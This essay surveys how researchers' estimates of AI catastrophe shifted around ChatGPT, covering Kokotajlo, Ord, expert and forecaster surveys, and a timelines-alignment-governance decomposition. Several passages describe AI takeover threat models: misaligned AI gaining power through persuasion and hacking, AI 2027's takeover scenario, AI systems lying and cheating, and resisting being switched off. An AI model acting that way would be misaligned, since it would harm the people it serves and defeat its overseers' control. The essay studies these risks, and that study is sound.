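By June 2024 Kokotajlo had lost hope that OpenAI would act responsibly. The New York Post quotes him as saying that OpenAI and other companies had adopted a "move fast and break things" approach, and that this was the opposite of what such a powerful and poorly understood technology needs. According to 80,000 Hours, he risked millions of dollars in shares by resigning without signing an agreement not to criticize the company.

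The same newspaper article gives Kokotajlo's separate 50% estimate for researchers achieving artificial general intelligence. Like Bengio's 50% for human-level AI, this is a forecast about the technology, not a p(doom) or a judgment of OpenAI. But Kokotajlo's timelines do affect his p(doom), since he wrote in 2023 that he would be much more optimistic if he thought they were longer. Short timelines make a careless company more dangerous because they leave only a few years to correct it.

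In 2023 Kokotajlo gave OpenAI's growing attention to the danger as one reason for lowering his p(doom). He later lost faith in the company, which should have raised his estimate again, but the published figure was still 70%. Better news about something else may have offset the effect, the figure may have been too rough to reflect it, or the Times may have repeated his older estimate. The newspaper's wording, which included severe harm to humanity, may also cover more than he meant by "doom".

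In 2025 Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies build human-level AI by 2027 and AI takes over by 2030. In the scenario he mentioned in 2023, the takeover came in 2027. The later date doesn't prove that he had lengthened his timelines, because a scenario need not match its author's median forecast. An online table lists his p(doom) as 70–80% in April 2025. If that is right, he may have become slightly more worried, but the range includes the figure he gave two years before.

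### Ord's list of opposing changes

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord, an Oxford philosopher, put the total risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, and the risk from AI that isn't aligned with human values at one in ten. He reviewed his estimates for climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk on 4 February 2024.

When Ord wrote the book, the most advanced AI systems were agents that learned to win games such as Go and StarCraft, and they kept getting better at beating their opponents. This fitted the danger that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had described and that Ord had focused on. Language models don't automatically pursue goals like this, so he thought the old scenario no longer applied directly. People could turn them into agents but didn't have to. Developers might use a very capable system that isn't an agent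 to help make agents safe, or governments might ban advanced agents and still allow everything else.

Like Leike, Ord saw an advantage in how much language models had learned about human values from about a trillion words of text. The remaining difficulty was making an AI care about those values, and Barnett and Yudkowsky's argument had also come down to this.

Ord was less sure how the shift to language models would affect the speed of progress. Learning from human writing had brought AI quickly towards the human level, but he thought progress might level off there because the text itself is at that level. Going further might require a new kind of training and happen more slowly. On the other hand, language models need so much computing power that AI laboratories had come to depend on large companies, which wanted quick products and more say over the research. He considered the overall effect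 of the shift mixed.

Readers questioned the two more hopeful parts of Ord's argument in the online discussion of *The Precipice Revisited*. One noted that the industry was already trying to build agents, and that Anthropic's Claude could now operate a computer. Another didn't think the evidence strongly supported a plateau near the human level. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, so in mathematics at least they didn't stop at the level of the best humans. Ord had allowed for this by saying that models might not surpass the best humans "without some new approach". But his reassurance about agents depended on people being willing not to build them. A third reader saw an advantage in the cost of computing that Ord had left out, since expensive hardware slows development and governments can track it.

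Ord was certain that racing made things worse. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had been competing for years, but in 2023 the race spread to some of the world's largest companies. Microsoft used OpenAI's technology in its Bing chatbot to challenge Google's search business. Google merged its two AI laboratories and concentrated on larger language models and faster releases. Ord worried that these companies understood the dangers less well than the laboratories did. He thought they might push for riskier products, resist useful regulation, and make it harder for a laboratory to stop if it thought its system was becoming too dangerous.

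Governments had meanwhile begun to act. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 made the public more aware of AI, The Elders, a group of former world leaders, said AI was an existential threat without proper global regulation. In late 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration at a British summit, and both Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. The danger had gone from an academic concern to a major topic in world politics, which Ord called an amazing change for 16 months.

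Ord gave no new total. He said that none of his estimates had moved very far, and that for AI he saw many changes but no clear direction. He had usually rounded his figures to the nearest factor of ten, so anything from about 3% to 32% became one in ten. His private estimate for AI could therefore have gone from 5% to 25% without changing the number in his book.

In the part of the talk about climate change, Ord distinguished between reducing a risk, as cutting emissions does, and learning that it was always lower than people feared, for example because the climate is less sensitive to carbon. Either would lower a forecaster's estimate. The same distinction applies to p(doom). An effective AI treaty would reduce the risk, while a discovery that neural networks easily learn human values would show that the risk had been lower all along. Most of Kokotajlo's reasons in 2023 concerned changes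 in the risk itself rather than discoveries about how high it already was.

### Institutions and technical difficulty

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares object to giving a single p(doom), because one person may have a high number since they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. They would prefer several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. They worry that if most people with high numbers hold the second view but everyone assumes they hold the first, the numbers will discourage efforts that could prevent a disaster.

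Hendrycks's argument about competition mostly belongs in the second group. He proposed technical safeguards, such as a built-in "conscience" that blocks an AI's harmful actions and automatic inspection of its network. But he thought these would not be enough without institutions, including regulation and groups of cooperative AIs that restrain selfish ones. A reliable way to align a single system would do little to weaken his argument until every serious competitor had to use it.

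The same discovery would remove much of Kokotajlo's fear. He expected developers to train AI for ambitious real-world tasks, and thought it would probably end up with ambitious goals that differ from ours. It could then gain power through ordinary persuasion, hacking and engineering, perhaps over several years. But about two-thirds of the 30% chance he gave to things going well came from people agreeing not to build the dangerous kinds of AI for long enough to end the immediate danger. Only about a third came from researchers finding a good enough solution in time. So he relied on institutions mainly because he thought the technical problem was hard and time was short.

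Ord emphasized governance in his account of what had changed, but he didn't say how much of his one-in-ten estimate depended on it. The pandemic had also given him a reason to be cautious about it. In *The Precipice* he had expected a clear and present danger to unite humanity, but he learned that such unity lasts only a few months before people divide along the old political lines. He still thought governments were moving in the right direction on AI, though he expected the norms and treaties that would keep such risks low to take decades.

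## What repeated surveys and forecasting panels recorded

Hendrycks, Kokotajlo and Ord were already known for their work on AI risk, so their estimates had an audience. Surveys also include researchers whom nobody interviews, among them those whose opinions haven't changed. The clearest comparison comes from two surveys of machine learning researchers, one finished almost four months before ChatGPT's release and the other held seven months after GPT-4's. Between the surveys, the forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, while the median estimate for human extinction stayed at about 5%.

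### People working on AI risk

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a short survey to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 of them (38%) replied. They included researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and two university groups. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" and then because of "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

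The mean answer for too little research was about 30%, and the median was 20%. For AI systems not doing what people intended, the mean was about 40% and the median 30%. Scott Alexander's March 2023 list gives "about 30%" for people working in alignment, a figure that probably comes from the 30% mean.

Some of the variation came from how respondents read the questions. One gave 50% for AI systems not doing what people intended, but added that on a narrower reading the answer would be closer to 15%. Another wasn't sure whether to count a future that is far better than the present but could have been better still, and tried to give an answer between the two readings.

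The five MIRI researchers with estimates from 66% to 98% took part in this survey. They were 19% of the respondents who named an employer, and MIRI staff were about 15% of the people Bensinger contacted, so the institute wasn't badly overrepresented.

Bensinger also used the survey to test a prediction he had made in 2017. He had expected at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations to see more than a 10% chance that unsolved technical problems would permanently ruin much of the future. Only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but that his prediction might also have been wrong at the time. Nobody can tell how much each contributed, because he hadn't run the survey in 2017.

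Drawing a trend from polls like these would be misleading, as a survey from August 2020 shows. It went to 135 prominent AI safety and governance researchers, many of them at the same organizations, and 75 replied. Their median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. One of the people who ran the survey pointed out that these answers should have been higher than Bensinger's, because the question covered any such catastrophe, whatever the mechanism, but they were lower. The median appears to double or triple in the nine months between the surveys, more likely because of differences in wording and in who replied than because researchers suddenly became more pessimistic.

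Nobody seems to have put Bensinger's two questions to the same organizations again after ChatGPT's release. The closest later survey dates from February 2026, when the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Each falls between the 2021 figures for Bensinger's two questions, but this does not show that views stayed the same, because the summit question added a deadline and asked about a different event, and the organizers chose whom to invite. One critic guessed that attendees represented only about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

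### Machine learning researchers before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts, the research group that interviewed Christiano in 2019, has run much larger surveys since 2016, led by Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the two conducted just before and after ChatGPT's release. In the summer of 2022, 738 researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, responded. The October 2023 survey added four more conferences and journals and received 2,778 responses. About 17% of the people contacted took part in 2022 and 15% in 2023.

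Most respondents work on AI without specializing in its dangers. In 2023 only about 10% said they had a particular interest in the social effects of machines smarter than humans. The surveys therefore show how a much broader group answered the same questions before and after the new models appeared, but they can't show whether concerned researchers changed their opinions.

Grace and her colleagues defined human-level AI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2060 in the 2022 survey and in 2047 in the 2023 survey. From 2016 to 2022, that date had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. The date for a 10% chance moved much less between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2029 to 2027.

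The forecast dates depend heavily on the question's wording. In 2023, half the respondents estimated the probability of human-level AI by several fixed dates, and they put a 50% chance 34 years away, compared with 17 years for the half who estimated dates for several fixed probabilities. The wording doesn't explain why the forecast moved closer, because even 34 years is shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

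In another version of the question, Grace and her colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every human job. This sounds almost the same as every task, yet the 50% date was about 70 years later, at 2116, down from 2164 in the 2022 survey. They couldn't explain the gap. This makes their data poor evidence of when powerful AI will arrive, though still good evidence that researchers came to expect it sooner.

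The answers about extinction changed much less.

| What respondents estimated | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI has an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | Median 5%, mean 14% (559 people) | Median 5%, mean 9% (2,704 people) |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
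| Human inability to control advanced AI causes that outcome | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
| Future AI advances cause that outcome within 100 years | – | Median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people) |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. Alexander's list has 5–10% for machine learning researchers, which matches the two 2022 medians for extinction or disempowerment.

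In both years, the median probability was twice as high for human extinction from losing control of AI as for extinction from AI in general. It should have been lower, because the general question already covers extinction through loss of control. Each respondent saw only one of these questions, chosen at random, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. The mention of losing control may have brought a particular disaster to mind. The extra words made a bigger difference to the median than the year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

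### How much a steady 5% can hide

The median answer was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the share of respondents who put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. A median can stay the same while many answers change, especially when people tend to choose round numbers. If another 2% or so of respondents had answered 10% or higher in 2022, that year's median would have been 10%.

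That fall may not mean researchers became less worried after ChatGPT. The averages for the questions about extinction barely moved, and different people answered in the two years. Surveying four more conferences and journals in 2023 probably had little effect, since the 58% of respondents that year who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave very similar answers to the full group. But only 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023. If people who worried about AI were more likely to finish in 2022, that could explain some of the drop.

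Small samples are also a problem. An earlier version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 149 people answered the general extinction question in 2022. Their answers varied so widely that the mean of 15.7% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a three-point rise or fall in the true average the next year could have gone undetected.

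Another team's survey gives a further reason not to read much into a change of a few points. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences in 2019, and 524 took part. The respondents' median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. Researchers may have become less worried and then more worried again, but differences between the surveys could also explain the pattern.

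AI Impacts has since published a 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which sums up its respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Researchers evidently expected powerful AI earlier than they had in the previous survey, as had happened before. "Unsafe" is harder to interpret, because it could fairly describe a 5% chance of extinction as well as a higher one.

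### Whether worried researchers inflated the results

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part, so the 5% could be too high if worried people were more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some AI researchers objected to how the questions framed the risk and to the survey's funding links with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith wrote his report, was one of the funders.

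Grace answered these criticisms in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She wrote that much of the money went to paying respondents, to get replies from people who weren't especially interested in the subject. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Few people dropped out when they reached the questions about extinction. The median would still have been 5% even if the least worried 5% had left early and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question near the end.

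Her best evidence is that respondents who said they had thought only a little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. People with almost no interest in AI risk are unlikely to have taken the survey to draw attention to it.

Women took part at about two-thirds of the normal rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia took part at 84% of the normal rate and tended to give higher probabilities of extinction. Correcting for their lower participation would therefore make the results slightly more pessimistic.

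This suggests that the 5% is a fair summary of what AI researchers think, but they may have no special ability to predict extinction. Grace accepts that the researchers' guesses are probably unreliable. She thinks they are still worth having, because people often used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the surveys show that many do.

The 2023 respondents' forecasts about AI's abilities have already turned out much too cautious in mathematics. They expected it to take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about three years after the survey. This is a reason to distrust the 2047 date, which may also be much too late. It is weaker evidence against the 5%, since people can underestimate how fast a technology will improve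 and still be right, or even too pessimistic, about how dangerous it is.

### Superforecasters and experts

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with people who are unusually good at forecasting in general. The 88 "superforecasters" had earned the name through their records in earlier forecasting contests. Another 59 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 studied existential risk more broadly. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with these results, according to Grace and colleagues:

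| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The AI experts estimated a probability of extinction about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. The AI experts' interval is very wide because the group was small and disagreed a great deal. It overlaps slightly with the superforecasters' interval, whereas the interval for general existential risk experts does not overlap with the superforecasters' at all.

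Individual participants differed far more than the groups did. Seven of the experts and superforecasters answered exactly zero. Among the others, the middle 90% of answers ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions on questions that could be checked, but nobody has such a record on human extinction. The experts know more about the technology or the danger, but many of them presumably chose their field because they were already worried. This applies most obviously to existential risk researchers, who gave the highest median estimate.

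The 3% from AI experts and the 5% from machine learning researchers may be consistent, because the two groups were asked different questions. The tournament covered only extinction by 2100. Most of the AI Impacts questions had no deadline, and they also counted outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power.

In the same research project, college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the format of the question. People gave much lower estimates if they first saw examples of the odds of rare events. Someone who says 5% may mean only that extinction is unlikely but possible, without having thought about how 5% differs from 0.05%.

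AI researchers might be less susceptible to this because they work with numbers. Respondents who had thought more about the risks of AI also tended to give higher probabilities, so Grace and colleagues doubted that more practice with small risks would make the answers far lower. But people may think a lot about AI risk because they were already worried, so this is weak evidence that careful thought raises the estimate.

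### Individual changes within a group

The AI Impacts surveys can't show how many researchers changed their minds between 2022 and 2023. Suppose half of a group goes from 5% to 15% and the other half goes from 15% to 5%. The average is 10% both times, although everyone's odds have changed by a factor of more than three. Among individual researchers, Hendrycks became more pessimistic while Kokotajlo became less so. Averaging their estimates would combine these changes and omit the reasons for them.

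One advantage of surveys over interviews is that people can answer anonymously. A respondent to the August 2020 survey recalled worrying that giving their real probabilities might make them or the community look strange, but gave them anyway. The respondent had also noticed that, in two conversations with people who might be put off, they had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities of very powerful AI arriving soon.

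If this was common, some of the alarming estimates that appeared in 2023 may have been old opinions that people had become more willing to share. ChatGPT and the public statements that followed made it much more respectable to talk about AI catastrophe. A researcher who had privately believed 30% for years but told people 10% could start saying 30% without having changed their mind. Detecting this would require an earlier private or anonymous answer from the same person.

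Among people surveyed at the 2026 summit, those who expected human-level AI sooner gave somewhat higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in timelines accounted for only about 6% of the variation in those probabilities. The correlation doesn't show how a person's estimate would change if their timelines became shorter, because people with short timelines may also have differed in other ways, such as how hard they thought alignment was.

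Measuring how individuals change their forecasts requires surveying the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute now does this every month with a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the eighth round, in April and May 2026, included questions about how soon AI might make rapid progress. The panel started too late to record its members' reactions to ChatGPT, but it can show which members change their forecasts after the next surprise.

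## Separating alignment difficulty from timelines and governance

A researcher's overall p(doom) doesn't show why they changed their mind, however often they update it. It could rise because they expect powerful AI sooner, because they think AI will be harder to align, or because they have lost faith in governments. A few people have tried to separate these reasons by asking for a probability for each, but the answers are harder to interpret than they look.

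A simple formula for the risk from misaligned AI is

P = T × M × G.

T is the probability that advanced AI arrives by a given date. M is the probability that it is misaligned if it arrives. G is the probability that institutions fail to contain it if it arrives and is misaligned. Carlsmith's six claims have much the same structure but split the argument into more steps.

Suppose a forecaster starts with 50% for T, 40% for M and 50% for G:

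0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10.

Two years later they expect AI much sooner, but the good behaviour of language models has impressed them:

0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.10.

They have become much more hopeful about alignment, but their p(doom) is 10% both times, so the totals alone don't show the change. Ord's many changes with no clear direction could have cancelled out in the same way. So could changes among the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, whose median estimate stayed at 5% while their timelines shortened.

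### Dividing a change among the factors

If the forecaster also loses confidence in governments and raises G to 70%, the total becomes 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 14%, four points higher than the original 10%. The number of points attributed to shorter timelines depends on the order of the changes. Changing T first raises the total by 6 points, from 10% to 16%, while changing it last raises the total by 5.25 points, from 8.75% to 14%.

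There are six possible orders, and the differences between them can be large.

| Order of changes | Timelines | Alignment | Governance | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines, alignment, governance | +6 | −6 | +4 | +4 |
| Timelines, governance, alignment | +6 | −8.4 | +6.4 | +4 |
| Alignment, timelines, governance | +3.75 | −3.75 | +4 | +4 |
| Alignment, governance, timelines | +5.25 | −3.75 | +2.5 | +4 |
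| Governance, timelines, alignment | +8.4 | −8.4 | +4 | +4 |
| Governance, alignment, timelines | +5.25 | −5.25 | +4 | +4 |

Easier alignment lowers the total by 3.75 to 8.4 percentage points, depending on the order in which the three changes are applied. It removes more risk when dangerous AI is likely to arrive and institutions are likely to fail. The forecaster changed all three probabilities over the same two years, so none of the six possible orders is the right one.

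Ratios avoid this problem. T grew by a factor of 1.6, M shrank to 0.625 of its old value, and G grew by a factor of 1.4. Multiplying these in any order gives 1.4, which is the ratio of 14% to 10%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

0.47 − 0.47 + 0.34 = 0.34.

By this measure, shorter timelines and easier alignment cancel exactly, and the net increase is the same size as the effect of governance.

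This works only if the whole estimate is a product. If the forecaster adds 5 points for people misusing obedient AI, the total goes from 15% to 19%, and the three ratios no longer multiply to the overall change. Ratios also don't help if a change in one factor causes a change in another.

### How the factors affect one another

Safety researchers are less likely to succeed with five years to work than with thirty, so M should be higher if AI arrives early. G may be higher too, because governments take years to write laws and negotiate treaties.

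Some forecasters try to remove the influence of timelines by giving a conditional estimate, such as the chance of catastrophe if human-level AI arrives by 2070. This takes out only the direct effect, which is the chance that such AI arrives at all. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance of catastrophe if it arrives before 2040 and a 20% chance if it arrives between 2040 and 2070. They think that if it comes by 2070, there is a one-in-four chance that it comes before 2040. Their conditional estimate is

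(0.25 × 0.50) + (0.75 × 0.20) = 0.275.

Then a new model persuades them that the chance of an early arrival is three in four:

(0.75 × 0.50) + (0.25 × 0.20) = 0.425.

Their conditional estimate has risen by 15 points, though they still think AI would be exactly as dangerous as before at either date.

Forecasters do seem to think speed matters in this way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the institute's regular panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Both optimists and pessimists explained that fast progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

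But lost preparation time may explain only part of that fivefold difference. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The rapid scenario has dangerous AI for more of the century, so its risk would be higher even if people were equally prepared.

Alignment problems can also lead to better governance. Some of the panelists expected warning events to bring in protective rules before a disaster could kill that many people. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance of a "warning shot" before AI passes his point of no return, meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the start of the COVID pandemic. He thinks there would be only a 15% chance of a well-designed agreement if the United States decided today that it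 wanted a pause and approached China. That estimate doesn't assume a warning shot, though he suggests that warning shots might lead the Trump administration to want a pause.

The total can therefore fall even when alignment looks harder. Suppose the forecaster with the original 10% watches AI systems lie and cheat, and raises M from 40% to 60%. They also expect the scandal to lead to strict regulation, so they lower G from 50% to 30%. Their total becomes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 9%.

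The behaviour of companies affects M as well as G. Alexander sees a 20-point difference in p(doom) between a good alignment team with years to work and a mediocre one that its company treats as an afterthought. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort to prevent one. In between, Plan D relies on a small team with limited computing power inside an AI company. Someone who loses faith in AI companies should therefore expect them to build more misaligned systems, as well as expect worse containment, so M would rise even if the technical problem were no harder.

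### Asking about timelines separately

In September 2022 the FTX Foundation's Future Fund, a grantmaker, offered large prizes to anyone who could change its views on AI. Nick Beckstead, who worked there, published three of his own probabilities as the starting point. He defined AGI roughly as AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

| Question | Beckstead | Move needed for $500,000 | Move needed for $1.5 million |
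|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | Down to 10% or up to 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | Down to 30% | – |
| Humanity loses control of AGI and suffers an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | Down to 7% or up to 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |

Beckstead didn't give a probability for AGI by 2070, but he described spreading his expectations over the century, with about twice as much weight at the beginning as at the end. That implies a probability of roughly 40% by 2070, so his total risk of loss of control from AGI developed by then is about 0.4 × 0.15 = 6%.

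The prize questions separated timelines from danger, so an essay could win by changing only one of the two estimates. But the 15% estimate of danger combined alignment with governance. Either a proof that alignment is nearly impossible or evidence that governments would never restrict AI could have raised it. Beckstead said he was sympathetic to Carlsmith's analysis and would probably change his mind if someone showed that Carlsmith's probabilities should be much higher or lower. He did not publish his own probabilities for the individual steps.

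A reader noticed that if an essay persuaded the fund that the risk was high, the fund would presumably spend more on reducing it, which would lower the risk. The right answer therefore depended partly on how the fund responded to it.

FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed and the fund's staff resigned, so Beckstead thought the prizes would probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, awarding $225,000 to six essays. Like the first contest, it asked about AGI by 2043 and about catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070, without separating alignment from governance.

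In August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT came out, Ajeya Cotra published a revision that covered only her timelines. She explained how her expectations had changed since her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy on when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as automating science would. In that report, she used the human brain as a guide to how much computing power such a system would need, then estimated when somebody could afford it.

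| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Chance by 2050 | 50% | 60% |
| Year by which the chance reaches 50% | About 2050 | About 2040 |

If someone with these timelines kept M × G at 20%, their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2036 would rise from 3% to 7%, but their estimate of the risk by 2050 would rise only from 10% to 12%. How large the revision looks therefore depends on the deadline.

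Cotra's most important reason was that she now thought automating most of the work of AI research might be enough, whereas she used to imagine an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. If human researchers needed another ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that made their field ten times faster would cut that to one year. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing power a dollar bought in 2020, and progress in deep learning had not stalled.

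Part of her revision came from reconsidering what would count as transformative rather than from seeing new models. She argued that automated AI research would soon lead to automated science, so the two definitions, though not identical, point to nearly the same period.

Cotra was also considering the possibility that fairly limited AI systems could make very fast progress on alignment some months or a year before anyone built a system capable of taking over the world. AI that speeds up research might therefore shorten timelines and also make alignment easier. She changed only her dates, but her reason for changing them could reasonably have lowered someone's M.

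A commenter asked how Cotra's dates allowed for regulation, since chip factories are expensive and governments could easily control them. Her original report did not model events that would halt the normal progress of AI research. If a forecaster later allows for a treaty that delays AI by twenty years, T will fall because of governance.

Timelines are still the easiest factor to track. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that Cotra's original central forecast of the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and that current estimates mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, plans to revise its timelines regularly, and its second update of 2026 shortened them slightly. It measures progress towards specific milestones, such as an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers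 than stop using AI to write code. There is no similarly clear date on which to check a forecast about alignment.

### Bensinger's snapshots

Rob Bensinger of MIRI covered more of the argument in 2023 with his "AI Views Snapshots", an image with about a dozen statements that people could fill in and share. He had grown tired of online discussions about whether someone was a "doomer" or an "accelerationist", and wanted people to give probabilities for specific claims.

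For timelines, he asked about AI that outperforms the best human scientists in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, with deadlines of 2035 and 2100. Other statements assumed that somebody had built such an AI and concerned the following ten years. People gave one probability that AI would be able to disempower humanity and another that it would do so. Someone who thinks AI will be powerful but friendly can therefore give 90% to the first and 5% to the second, a difference that a single p(doom) would not show. He also asked whether researchers would solve enough of the alignment problem in time, and whether governments would generally handle the risk reasonably.

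The format could quickly show where two people disagreed. When Audrey Tang, a minister in Taiwan's government, posted a snapshot, another participant saw that the two of them disagreed most about alignment and governance. The participant thought policymakers were starting to recognize the danger but doubted they would do so in time. Tang replied that governments could act quickly once people saw a specific harm to society, which might allow enough time to solve alignment.

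Tang's snapshot also showed how easily people can read the same question differently. Tang gave a 99% chance that the AI would exist by 2035 but only a 1% chance that it would exist by 2100. Readers saw a contradiction, but Tang expected human scientists to improve so much by 2100 that AI would no longer be better than the best of them.

The snapshot doesn't translate neatly into T × M × G. Its alignment statement is that researchers will solve enough of the problem "to prevent world-endangering AI from ever being built". This could prove false because nobody finds a solution, or because someone finds one and a reckless company ignores it. The statement about governments isn't conditional on AI being misaligned, so its probability can't be used for G either.

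Bensinger's own answers left a similar question open. He thought policy work was about 90% likely to be more useful than technical research for preventing AI catastrophes. A reader asked whether this was because he thought there was too little time or because he had lost hope in technical research altogether. The first reason is mainly about timelines and the second about alignment difficulty, but either would lead to the same estimate.

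### Whether people reason this way

People may base their p(doom) on an overall impression and choose factors that match it only when somebody asks.

In April and May 2023, just after GPT-4 came out, the Forecasting Research Institute held eight weeks of discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard during the project.

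Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. If T is the probability of reaching that level of AI, M × G would be about 23% for the worried group and about 0.13% for the sceptics, and nearly all of their disagreement would be about alignment and governance. But the groups disagreed far more about timelines for a more powerful kind of AI. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

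The sceptics and the worried group also disagreed about whether it would be hard for an advanced AI to kill everyone, which doesn't fit easily into any of the three factors. More generally, the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many animal species died out after humans arrived. Either starting point could influence all three factors.

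Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people working in or studying AI how far they agreed with nine statements, using Bensinger's definition of advanced AI. The survey found that beliefs about AI risk tend to cluster. Those who thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals also tended to think that people could always switch off a badly behaved AI and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, so the pattern may not hold for the whole profession.

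If AI is a tool without goals, it has no reason to resist being switched off, so people can hold both beliefs without having chosen them as a package. Somebody who stops thinking of AI as a tool will therefore probably raise both M and G. Calling one of these an alignment change and the other a governance change would count a single change of mind twice.

Someone can also change their total by calculating it differently, without learning anything about AI. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* revises an estimate of 3.38% that its author had given a year earlier. The earlier estimate started with 11 claims about how AI could lead to catastrophe, but the result seemed far too high, so the author reduced it to allow for possible biases. A year later some of the claims seemed likelier, but the estimate rose mainly because the author had decided this adjustment was completely wrong.

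Other people's opinions also influence researchers' estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative things each group could learn was whether their peers would change their minds. Hinton openly takes his colleagues' opinions into account by averaging their views with his own. Someone who follows their colleagues without noticing may later attribute the change to whatever new model came out that month.

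Cotra discussed this problem when she revised her timelines. A large change might make people trust her earlier judgment less, which gave her a reason to change too little. But most of her friends already expected AI soon, and shorter timelines made her choice of career look better. She was unsure how to correct for these pressures. Her technical reasons may be good but still not explain the exact size of the revision.

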